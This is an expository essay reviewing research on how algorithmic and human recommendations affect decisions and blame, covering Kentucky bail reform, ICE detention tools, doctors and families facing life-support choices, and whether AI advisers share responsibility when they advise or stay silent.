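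On June 8, 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the scores were calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The recommendation went far beyond existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at a score of about 4, but it set it at 14.

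Albright tests two theories about how such a recommendation affects judges. If it only informs them about the defendant's risk, their decisions should not change, because they already had the risk level. If it makes a wrongful release less damaging to them, lenient bail should become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stay about the same for high-risk ones.

Her first method compares how the two groups changed over time (a difference-in-differences design). High-risk cases indicate how lenient bail would have changed for the others without the recommendation, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. In data on about 131,000 cases, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. The starting rate was 31%, so this was an increase of about half. Lenient bail rose at every score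 from 0 to 13.

Albright's second method compares only defendants close to the line. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but after June 2011 only those with 13 got a recommendation for lenient bail. They were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the gap in lenient bail rates before the law from the gap after it (a difference-in-discontinuities design). Defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail before the law and 12.7 percentage points more likely after it. The recommendation seems to account for the difference of 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

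There was a complication. Before the law, judges did not have to hear the risk level, and after it they did. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing the prediction for the first time. Albright works out how much in a few steps:

1. At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line changed lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it.
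2. If the label mattered less before the law only because some judges never heard it, they heard it in 7.9/9.9 of cases, or about 80%.
3. The 6.2 points therefore include the effect of the recommendation plus 20% of the effect of being called "moderate" instead of "high".
4. The label effect can't be more than 8.1 points, since 80% of it has to fit inside the 6.5-point gap from before the law.
5. The effect of the recommendation is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is an increase of 30 to 40% in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

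This range is less certain than it looks because it assumes the 80% is exact, and that figure depends on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had heard the risk level in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

Albright also looks at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, a check that doesn't depend on the 80%. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label would have added almost no information. The rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Better information can't easily explain that increase.

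### Liability or something else

Albright's results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence about why. She infers reduced liability from what judges decided, and did not observe what blame they expected or received. Her comparison separates the effect of information about risk from all the other effects a recommendation might have, and reduced liability is only one of those.

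For example, judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature, whose wishes they saw in the law. They may also have followed the recommendation because it was easier, since an override required a reason. Giving a reason took only a few words on the phone, but even that small effort may have mattered when the whole decision took only minutes. Both explanations predict what Albright found, including the lack of change for high-risk defendants.

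She does offer some anecdotes. During New York City's recent bail reforms, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist said it was hard to ignore an algorithm that rates someone as high risk, "and you're just going to let them go?" The New York judges were citing a law that bound them, which protects them from blame much better than advice would. The therapist had only a rating, so the pressure does not seem to require an explicit recommendation.

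Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they used risk scores strategically to cope with competing pressures from the institutions around them. Esthappan also warns that the scores contain a lot of measurement error, so relying on them could eventually make judges' decisions look less legitimate. Interviews can show that judges think about scores this way, but not how many decisions this thinking changes.

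Evidence also suggests that fear of a visible mistake affects judges even when they have learned nothing new about the defendant in front of them. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, an NBER research summary, reports that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm at deciding whom to release. These judges released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious felony while on pretrial release.

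Many judges did not use whatever cover the Kentucky law gave them. Adding the 15-point rise in lenient bail to the starting rate of 31% gives 46%, so judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which blames judicial elections for weakening reforms, reports that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 points, when full compliance would have raised it by 37. Some defendants can afford to pay for their release, so when a judge drops the payment for one who would have paid, the rate of lenient bail rises but the release rate does not.

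Judges also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, another study of pretrial risk assessments, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Half of this variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges. An average effect like Albright's may therefore combine the responses of judges who barely noticed the recommendation with those of judges who relied on it heavily.

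### When the advice to release disappeared

Whereas the Kentucky law added a recommendation, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed one. Until 2017, its risk-assessment tool could recommend detaining a person, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. That year, ICE suddenly changed the tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases then fell by about half, from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions.

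Hausman also has evidence that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation, a consequence for officers that Albright could only infer. An officer who expects to be overruled has a good reason not to try, even if she thinks the person is harmless. Some of the fall in releases may also have come from supervisors overruling officers, rather than from officers deciding differently.

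However, the study is weak evidence about what happens when a tool makes no recommendation. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time as its recommendations, so the two effects can't be separated. ICE also removed the "release" recommendation without adding a "don't know" option. The tool could still recommend detention or refer the case, so an officer who wanted to release someone had to act against the tool or go through a supervisor. In terms of the model, ICE removed officers' protection from blame for releasing people but kept the penalty for releasing them against advice, whereas a neutral output would have removed both.

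### Judges facing an election

If a recommendation influences decisions partly by changing the blame for a mistake, it should have more influence when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

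The data cover 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of them, but judges usually felt free to disagree. Angelova and colleagues found that, over the whole period, 67% of defendants recommended for detention got out before trial, so judges had a lot of room to become more cautious when an election was near.

This greater caution achieved little, since rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. If judges had been paying closer attention and picking out the dangerous defendants, misconduct should have fallen. One possible explanation, based on the model, is that judges under pressure followed the advice when their own knowledge would have led them to release someone safely. But only 17 of the 55 judges were up for reelection, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

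It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the recommendation. An election makes every wrongful release more costly. In the bail example, doubling that cost from 3 to 6 lowers the threshold from 25% to about 14% even if no algorithm has advised the judge. High-risk defendants would be among the first affected. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study elected judges who saw only risk scores and check whether they became just as strict before a vote.

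### Pressure and cover

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that, without advice, the judge weighs the two errors as the public would. If so, a penalty for ignoring advice can only distort her decisions, and withholding the advice removes that penalty. Albright's judges, by contrast, face blame for releasing someone who offends, but nobody can prove them wrong about someone they kept in jail. This makes them too strict without advice, so advice to release can correct them.

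Suppose the public costs are still 1 and 3, so a judge should release anyone with a risk of up to 25%. One judge shares those values. Another fears losing her job over a wrongful release, so she counts it as 9. Advice to detain adds a penalty of 4, as before. Advice to release lets each judge pass on two thirds of the blame if the release goes wrong.

| The algorithm's advice | Judge who shares the public's values releases up to | Judge who fears for her job releases up to |
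|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% |
| Detain | 12.5% | 7% |
| Release | 50% | 25% |

The first judge decides best without advice, because any advice moves her away from 25%. The second judge reaches 25% only if the algorithm advises release. Without that advice, she would detain the defendant at 20% and would probably describe this as using her own judgment. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that pressure to follow advice may improve decisions if the decision-maker and the designer initially disagree about costs.

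The two judges would also feel differently about losing the recommendation. Advice to detain can only make a judge's position worse, because it adds a penalty, while advice to release can make it better, because somebody else takes part of the blame. When a system stops recommending, it therefore relieves judges of a burden in some cases and adds one in others, even though they see the same screen in both.

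One response is to withhold advice on one side only. The Kentucky law recommended leniency for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges don't seem to have taken the missing recommendation as advice to detain. High-risk defendants got lenient bail at nearly the same rate before and after the law, though there were few of them in the earlier period and judges already knew they were high risk. ICE's tool after 2017 was one-sided in the opposite direction, and releases fell.

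Choosing which option to recommend is a policy decision. Albright borrows the phrase "algorithmic social engineering" from Cowgill and Stevenson for recommendations that start from a prediction but serve policy aims. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail and set its score cutoff accordingly. A legislature that wanted more people in jail could have used the same scores to recommend money bail.

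A doctor may also need protection from blame. If the 84-year-old patient has a bleed on apixaban, the harm comes from a drug the doctor prescribed. If she has a stroke without it, people may attribute it to her age and her heart. Fear of blame might be one reason why the physicians in the study by Devereaux and colleagues would accept fewer extra bleeds than patients would, although the study did not test this. If so, a tool that lists evidence but leaves out "start apixaban" would not reduce the doctor's fear, and some patients who want the drug would go without it. A recommendation on the screen would make the doctor more comfortable prescribing the drug, but it would also make it harder to leave a very frail patient untreated.

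The protection a recommendation gives against blame also depends on someone else being willing to take part of that blame. Kentucky's judges could point to the legislature, which had publicly told them what to do. A doctor can point to a software company only if the hospital, the court and the patient's family accept that the company shares responsibility. Experiments on how observers assign blame suggest how likely that is. If the small print leaves all responsibility with the doctor, following the recommendation would protect her less, but the record would still show if she had ignored it.

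## When human doctors withhold their opinion

The doctor in the blood-thinner case has to advise as well as decide. Her 84-year-old patient may ask, "What would you do?", and the doctor can answer, go through the risks again, or say that it is up to the patient. Doctors debated how to respond long before chatbots existed, and a few researchers have studied the people who then have to choose. Choosing between terrible options seems to hurt people, though many still want to make the choice themselves, and they differ on whether they want the doctor's opinion first. There is much less evidence that hearing the opinion makes them feel better.

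### Four models of the doctor's role

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four simplified ideals of how a doctor should treat a patient's values. The paper's example is a 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and back at work, whose surgeons have found a breast cancer that has not reached her lymph nodes. She has to decide about radiation and chemotherapy, and the studies then available disagreed about whether chemotherapy helped women like her. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* still draws on the four models.

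| Model | What the doctor does | Advice on chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Decides what is best and selects information that will encourage the patient to agree | Have it |
| Informative | Gives all the relevant facts and carries out the patient's choice | None |
| Interpretive | Helps the patient work out what she wants and suggests the treatment that fits | Skip it |
| Deliberative | Also argues for the health-related values the doctor finds most worthwhile | Join a trial that is testing it |

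The interpretive doctor thinks the patient has too much going on in her life for months of treatment with a doubtful benefit. The deliberative doctor says a trial would give her excellent care and help women who get the disease later, and adds that he has no part in running it. All the doctors who advise her recommend radiation, but they give three different answers on chemotherapy from much the same evidence. A skeptic could take that as a reason for doctors to withhold their opinions.

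Emanuel and Emanuel draw the opposite conclusion. The informative doctor, who works much like an information-only tool, may not recommend anything for fear of competing with the patient for control. But they argue that being a good doctor includes being able to combine the facts, experience of similar cases and knowledge of this patient into a recommendation. Patients also expect their doctor to care about them, and a doctor who recites survival rates and waits for instructions doesn't seem to care.

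Their main objection is that the informative model assumes patients already know what they want. People are often unsure, and they can also have what philosophers call second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want to smoke. If autonomy includes examining one's own values, talking with someone who knows the patient well and is willing to disagree can make her more autonomous, and a doctor who withholds an opinion leaves her without that help.

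Emanuel and Emanuel therefore prefer the deliberative model, with exceptions. In an emergency, a doctor may have to act first. A leukemia patient who had decided against more chemotherapy but now hopes to live until her first grandchild is born needs help sorting out her conflicting wishes. At a walk-in clinic, a doctor who meets a patient once and knows little about her may be right to give only the facts.

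### The case for non-directive counseling

Genetic counselors have long tried to avoid steering their clients, an approach known as non-directive counseling. Suppose a pregnant woman learns that her fetus has Down syndrome. A non-directive counselor will explain what the condition usually involves and may put her in touch with families who live with it, but won't say whether she should continue the pregnancy.

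Counselors have good reasons not to say whether they think a couple should continue a pregnancy. No medical finding settles the question, and two couples who understand the same test result equally well may reasonably choose differently. The parents, not the counselor, will raise the child or live with having ended the pregnancy. A frightened couple may also find it hard to treat an expert's view as just one more opinion.

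Genetic counselors also have reason to be wary of any professional view about who should be born, because in the 20th century governments in the United States and several European countries sterilized people whom officials considered unfit to have children. Even gentle advice could change how many people with a given condition are born if most counselors leaned the same way.

Emanuel and Emanuel list similar objections to the deliberative model. Doctors have no special knowledge of how much health should matter compared with everything else in a person's life. The advice a patient got would depend on which doctor she saw. Most patients come for treatment, not to discuss their values. A doctor who means only to persuade can also end up deciding for the patient.

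They reply that persuading someone differs from imposing a decision, and that patients already choose doctors partly for their values. For example, a pregnant woman may look for an obstetrician who does few prenatal tests. But the family of a patient in intensive care usually can't choose and has to deal with whichever doctor is on duty.

The argument for withholding an opinion also depends on the question. Few people object when a doctor tells them to stop smoking, because most smokers want to stay healthy. The argument is much stronger for prenatal testing, where people disagree about what makes a life worth living or a family happy.

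A doctor can also influence the outcome without giving an opinion, by not offering a treatment. As with a slanted list of evidence, the family may not know that the treatment was left out. *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions*, which draws on interviews with doctors, warns that doctors who limit treatment without a shared decision risk imposing their own values and biases on vulnerable patients. The profession accepts that surgeons may decline to offer an operation, but has not settled whether hospital and intensive care doctors have the same discretion.

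### What relatives want

When a patient in intensive care is too ill to decide, relatives usually have to say whether to continue life support. White, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?*, showed 169 people in this position two videos of a doctor talking to a patient's family. The videos differed only in whether the doctor gave a recommendation.

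According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, the patient in the videos was a 72-year-old man who had spent three weeks in intensive care with lung failure, kidney failure and a stroke. He had a 90% chance of dying in the hospital and would never live independently again if he survived. He had told his daughter that he wouldn't want that kind of life.

Of the relatives, 56% preferred the doctor who recommended limiting life support, 42% preferred the one who made no recommendation, and 2% thought both were equally acceptable. The 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from about 49% to 64%, so it isn't certain that most relatives want a recommendation. J. Randall Curtis, then president of the American Thoracic Society, told Medical Xpress (2009) that the study had changed his practice, because he had assumed that almost all families would want one.

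The 42% is surprising because the daughter's decision was relatively easy. Her father was very likely to die and had already said what he wanted, so a recommendation would mostly have been based on his values rather than the doctor's. Relatives who know less about the patient's wishes might want more guidance or be more suspicious of it.

The reasons people gave included their view of the doctor's proper role, how they expected a recommendation to affect their relationship with the doctor, and whether they expected it to leave the family with more or less regret. White and colleagues measured what people preferred after watching a video, and didn't test whether a recommendation makes anyone feel less distressed or guilty.

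*An empirical study of surrogates' preferred level of control* (Johnson, Bautista and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 230 relatives about how much control they wanted over medical decisions. For decisions about life support, 55% wanted the final say, 40% wanted to share the decision with the doctor, and 5% wanted to leave it to the doctor. They wanted much less control over the technical question of which antibiotic to use. Their answers also depended on how much they trusted the doctor.

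Relatives can want the final say and still want the doctor's advice, which may explain why some studies find much more agreement among them. *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, a study from China, cites earlier work in which 75 to 90% of relatives wanted either to share the decision or to make it themselves after considering the doctors' recommendations. Because that range combines two preferences, we can't tell from it how many people would rather hear no recommendation.

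White and colleagues suggest that doctors ask relatives whether they want a recommendation. This seems right, and it takes almost no effort. But people can be wrong about what will help them. A relative who declines the doctor's opinion on Monday may wish by Friday that she had heard it, and a doctor who asks only once won't find out.

### Effort, distress and guilt

People who must choose without advice have to put effort into weighing the options, may find the choice distressing, and may feel guilty for years. Relieving one of these burdens may not relieve the others. A clear table of risks saves effort, but it won't stop a daughter from wondering whether she gave up on her father too soon. The medical studies did not measure effort, although some of the experiments with AI tools did.

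The most direct evidence on guilt comes from *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009), which analyzed 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew or limited life support. In the nine interviews from the United States, the parents had made that decision, and in the ten from France, the doctors had. Researchers first contacted the parents two or three months after the death.

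The American parents often spoke of guilt and self-blame. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents expressed guilt, even indirectly. A French mother who worked as an intensive care nurse said she had never blamed herself and did not regret making the decision, because she hadn't made it.

Neither group was content with its role. Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in treatment decisions but wished they had been spared this decision. Some French parents were glad that the doctors had decided, while others resented not being asked. Parents in both countries wanted to know about their child's condition and the available treatments.

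Who made the decision may not fully explain the difference in guilt. French doctors gave less information, American parents saw more changes of staff, and people in the two countries may differ in how much they trust doctors. The interviews also compare parents who decided with parents who didn't, rather than parents who decided with and without advice. An American parent might have felt just as guilty after hearing a firm recommendation.

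To separate some of these factors, Botti and colleagues ran experiments with students at Cornell University. The students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain hemorrhage who had been on a ventilator for three weeks. If the doctors turned it off, she would die. If they kept it on, she had about a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with impairments so severe that she could not speak, walk or interact with others.

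In the first experiment, students rated feelings such as distress, worry and guilt on a scale from 1 to 9, and the team combined the ratings into one score. When the ventilator was turned off, students who had made the choice scored 7.35, and those whose doctors had made it scored 6.61. But when the doctors announced their decision without mentioning that treatment could continue, students scored 7.53, about the same as those who had to choose. Hiding the alternatives to spare people's feelings may therefore make them feel worse.

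Doubt about the decision doesn't seem to explain why choosing felt worse. The students who chose were more confident that it was the best decision (6.77 against 5.59). They rated how much they liked having to make it at only 1.60, yet they had little wish for the doctors to have made it instead (2.74). In a second experiment, where the doctors continued the treatment, students who had to choose also felt worse than those who didn't (6.97 against 6.25).

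A third experiment comes closest to testing a recommendation. Some of the students heard the doctors say that, in their opinion, the only option was to withdraw treatment. The table gives the average negative feelings in each group.

| | The parents chose | The doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors gave no such opinion | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Doctors said nothing else could be done | 6.81 | 6.89 |

When doctors withheld their opinion, choosing felt clearly worse than having the doctors choose, but the difference disappeared when they gave it. Botti and colleagues conclude that a doctor's framing could reduce the emotional burden of choosing while leaving the choice with the patient.

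The data don't support that conclusion well enough. The gap closed because choosers felt 0.61 points better and the others felt 0.49 points worse. The two groups of choosers had only 28 and 36 students, so their improvement could easily be due to chance. The doctors' statement was also stronger than most recommendations because it implied that there was no real alternative. And the participants were students imagining a dying baby for extra course credit, so how they felt during those 15 minutes doesn't show whether they would feel guilty a year later.

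Lasting regret is common among real families. *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients*, a plan for a review of the research, cites an estimate that about 19% of relatives who decide for intensive care patients have moderate to severe long-term regret. The estimate doesn't show how many of them had received a recommendation. To find out whether advice helps, researchers would need to offer recommendations to randomly chosen families and ask all the families about guilt months later, which none of these studies did.

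Doctors may also have their own reasons for staying silent. Botti and colleagues cite research in which Americans often saw patient choice as a way for doctors to protect themselves by shifting responsibility to families. Families who believe this may feel both responsible for the decision and alone in making it.

### Letting a machine choose

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls a choice tragic when moral duties or values conflict in a way no decision can resolve, so that something of moral importance is lost whatever the person does. If making such a choice does lasting harm, it might be better for someone or something else to make it. Danaher argues that machines can sometimes relieve people of a real moral burden in this way.

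Danaher gives the example of a physician who has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Some philosophers deny that this is a true dilemma, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others say the physician can settle it by working out which choice saves more years of healthy life. Danaher, who draws on the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, replies that these arguments don't remove the conflict for the person who has to choose. The American mother who spoke of an execution described a similar conflict. She thought the decision was right for her son, "but I felt against it."

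According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by convincing themselves that nothing tragic is involved, by handing the choice to somebody else, or by making it and living with the psychological consequences. A doctor who decides in place of the parents may suffer those consequences instead, but a machine presumably won't. Danaher therefore thinks machines can make delegation less burdensome, provided society accepts that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the outcome. He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and adds that some machines could make tragic choices harder.

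An AI that replies "this decision is yours" leaves the whole moral burden with the user, which is the opposite of what Danaher proposes. A recommendation falls between the two, because the user still decides but may feel that she did not decide alone.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, report a laboratory experiment suggesting that people rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The experiment was about how people judge outcomes produced by a machine, so "guilt" here may be closer to blame from others than to what the American parents described. Feier and colleagues also warn that if machines make it easier to escape guilt, people have a stronger incentive to hand over morally sensitive decisions. A hospital that wanted to avoid hard conversations with families could use Danaher's argument as an excuse.

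Another reply is that some choices should stay with the people who must live with them. Williams described a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels a special kind of regret. Most people would think less of him if he felt nothing. Perhaps a parent's pain at ending treatment is similarly part of loving the child, and software designers shouldn't try to remove it. But the French parents grieved without blaming themselves, and it would be absurd to say they loved their children less.

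The better argument for leaving the choice with the family is that the right answer may depend on what they value. A machine that chose for them would have to guess their values, and if it guessed wrong, they would have lost the decision and have no one to complain to. Danaher's proposal is therefore most convincing for cases like the physician with two patients, where one person must choose between other people's lives and a rule agreed in advance could spare her the choice. It is much less convincing for Julie's parents, and even most of the students who hated choosing didn't want to give the choice up.

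### What carries over to AI

The findings about people who have to choose probably carry over to chatbot users. If relatives differ on whether they want a doctor's opinion, users will presumably differ on whether they want a chatbot's, so a chatbot could ask before it gives or withholds one. More evidence also won't necessarily make a choice less painful. The students who chose for Julie were fairly sure they were right and still felt worse than those who didn't choose.

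It is less clear that advice from an AI would comfort people as a doctor's might. A doctor has examined the patient, will probably see the family again, and can be held accountable for bad advice. If a father says "the doctors told us nothing more could be done", his relatives will probably accept the explanation. If he says a chatbot told him, they may question why he consulted one. The results from Feier and colleagues suggest that machines might relieve guilt better than people do, but their experiment was about delegating a task. None of these studies compared advice from a doctor with the same advice from an AI.

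The case for giving an opinion also depends heavily on the doctor knowing the patient. Emanuel and Emanuel accept that a doctor at a walk-in clinic may give only the facts, and a first conversation with a chatbot is much like a walk-in visit. A chatbot that has discussed a mother's illness with her son for six months has more to go on, though only what he has typed. It could reasonably offer him a view that it would withhold from a stranger.

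The genetic counselors' worry about influencing patients applies more strongly to AI. Doctors differ in their values, so a patient who distrusts one doctor's advice can ask another, and doctors' biases may partly cancel out across a country. A popular chatbot that slightly favored ending treatment could sway many families in that direction, just as one that slightly favored a political party could sway many voters.

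A patient whose doctor won't advise her can also ask why. A chatbot can give a reason too, but the user can't easily check whether it is the real one.

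## Who is blamed when the AI gave no recommendation

Families who ask a doctor "What would you do?" may partly want someone to share responsibility for the choice, and a doctor may want the same from an AI system. Suppose the system declines to make a recommendation, the doctor leaves her 84-year-old patient untreated, and the patient has a stroke. The family, the hospital and perhaps a jury will decide how much to blame the doctor. In experiments, people often split blame between a decision-maker and an adviser, even when the adviser is a machine. There is much less evidence about how people assign blame when the adviser could have given advice but didn't.

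### Why people want an adviser

*Taking Advice* (1997) reports an experiment in which people had a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task and could then take advice from others. Experienced people took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. The paper attributes this to a wish to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious. They may instead have been trying harder to get the important judgments right, since the paper inferred their motive from how much advice they took. If the paper's explanation is correct, a tool that withholds its recommendation when the stakes are high does so when people most want someone to share the blame.

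Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame more directly, by letting people spend points to punish each other. In each group of four, one player could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the remaining two players could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

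When the first player delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, the losers mainly punished the second player and punished the first player very little. First players seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible. Delegating to a die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time also shifted some blame, but less than delegating to a person.

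A company whose software displays "this decision is yours" is in a similar position to the first player. The comparison isn't exact, since the doctor would have had the final say anyway and the company doesn't gain from the patient's stroke. But if observers react the same way, they will focus their blame on the doctor, who made the last choice.

Bartling and Fischbacher also found that they could predict punishment best from how much each player's action had raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose 10% of doctors would leave a given patient untreated if an AI recommended treatment, and 40% would if it deferred to them. Deferring then raises the probability of no treatment by 30 percentage points, and the doctor's decision not to treat raises it by the remaining 60, to 100%. On a simple version of the measure, a third of the responsibility would belong to whoever made the system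 defer. However, the players in the experiment knew who had delegated, while a patient's family would rarely know that the software could have made a recommendation, let alone what other doctors do when they get one.

People also blame intermediaries who had no good option. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a later version of the game in which the second player could choose only between two unfair outcomes. First players who left the choice to this intermediary still received less punishment than those who chose selfishly themselves, and the intermediary received more than when the first player chose directly. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. People thus seem to blame someone who has a choice, even if none of the options would prevent the harm.

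### Sharing blame with a machine

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested whether people assign some of the blame to software. Each of 746 participants read one version of a story about a driver reaching a junction in poor visibility as another car approached. An AI assistant either warned the driver or was inactive, and the driver either crashed or didn't. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. In a follow-up, 194 people read about a crash involving a warning device without AI.

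| Change in average rating when the assistant was active | Driver | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants assigned some of the blame for a crash to an active AI assistant, although they still rated the driver 68 points more responsible. They assigned none to the device without AI. Longin and colleagues report that this device made no difference to the driver's rating either, but the rating fell by 17 points, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. An ordinary warning may therefore also slightly reduce the driver's blame.

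The ratings showed no detectable difference between warnings the assistant gave as spoken instructions and warnings it gave by vibrating the steering wheel. This suggests that an AI can share blame without naming an action. However, it is only a rough comparison between a recommendation and bare information, because vibrating the wheel at a junction amounts to an implicit recommendation to brake, while a list of evidence about blood thinners is much less clear about what to do.

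The inactive assistant is the closest case in these experiments to an AI that gave no advice. After a crash, participants rated it 143 points less responsible than the driver. But the assistant was unable to help, whereas a system that defers has processed the case and may have useful information, so people might view its lack of a recommendation quite differently.

Participants also gave the active assistant far more credit for avoiding a crash than blame for having one, a difference of 86 points. If this holds for medical software, a company that worries about its reputation has less reason to withhold recommendations than it might think. The risk of lawsuits over bad outcomes may still give it a reason to withhold them, since patients don't pay extra for good outcomes.

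*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) compared AI advisers with human ones. Its 200 participants saw descriptions of bail cases, based on real defendants in Florida, in which a judge received advice from either an AI program or another judge. Participants blamed the two kinds of adviser to a similar degree and saw them as similarly responsible for causing the outcome. They gave human advisers more responsibility for the task itself, which includes having the authority and skill to carry it out.

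The bail study can't show whether a judge escapes blame by following advice, because participants rated only the adviser. It also didn't test what happens when a judge rejects advice or gets none, since the judge followed the advice in every case. Two smaller results are still relevant to withholding advice. Participants blamed advisers more when they had recommended release than when they had recommended detention, which gives a cautious maker a reason to have its AI withhold advice when it would otherwise recommend release. Participants also wanted a justification of the advice more than anything else from advisers, human or AI. When an AI gives no advice, people have nothing to ask it to justify, unless they think to ask why it gave none.

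Keeping a person in charge can also concentrate blame on that person. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged the other people and organizations connected with the AI less responsible and less deserving of punishment when it was supervised. A doctor using a system that never recommends is even more clearly in charge than one supervising a system that does, so people may blame her more and the system's maker less. However, the experiment tested AI systems that took actions themselves.

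### Blame for doing nothing

Other research suggests that people still blame a machine that stays out of a decision. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which 316 people judged a human or a robot that could save several lives by sacrificing one. They expected the robot more strongly than the human to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human for not doing so. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) describes three further studies, in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, but humans more for action.

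In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed robots more than humans for failing to act. In their story, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a train without brakes about to kill four miners. Switching it to a side track would save them but kill one miner working there. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine and excuse a human's reasons for holding back than a robot's.

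About 16% of the Japanese participants who read about a robot rejected the idea of judging it morally or shifted the blame to its designers, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies. These people are probably the most likely to blame the company when its AI declines to recommend.

It is uncertain how far this applies to advice. The robot in the mine was the only one who could act, and four people would certainly die if it did nothing. When an AI withholds a recommendation, a doctor can still prescribe the drug. Observers may feel that the AI's silence did not cause the stroke because the doctor made the final decision, much as the losers in the delegation game mostly punished whoever chose last.

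None of these experiments tested an AI that withheld useful advice. A new experiment could show people the same doctor treating the same stroke patient, and vary only whether the system recommended treatment, showed a score, deferred or was switched off. Participants would then divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the software company. Some of them should also learn why the system gave no recommendation. If the system was only 55% sure that the patient needed the drug, it had little useful advice to give, and blaming it for giving none would be odd. If it was 99% sure and its maker had programmed it never to say so, many people would probably blame the maker a lot.

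### Following and rejecting advice

Jurors' judgments matter more to doctors than those of survey participants. Lawton and colleagues cite *When does physician use of AI increase liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) as evidence that jurors find it more reasonable for a doctor to accept an AI's recommendation than to reject it, even when the recommendation departs from standard care. That comparison covers only doctors who received a recommendation, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who received none.

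That third case determines whether withholding helps. Suppose that, among patients who come to harm, jurors would find the doctor liable 20% of the time if she had followed the AI's advice, 45% if she had rejected it, and 30% if there was no advice. These figures are invented. If she follows the advice in a share $a$ of the cases, her average risk with advice is

$$20a + 45(1-a)$$

which equals 30 when $a$ is 60%. A doctor who follows the AI in 80% of these cases faces an average risk of 25% and loses protection if the recommendations disappear. One who follows it in only half of them faces 32.5% and is slightly safer without them. Withholding would therefore protect doctors who often disagree with the software, at the expense of those who usually agree with it.

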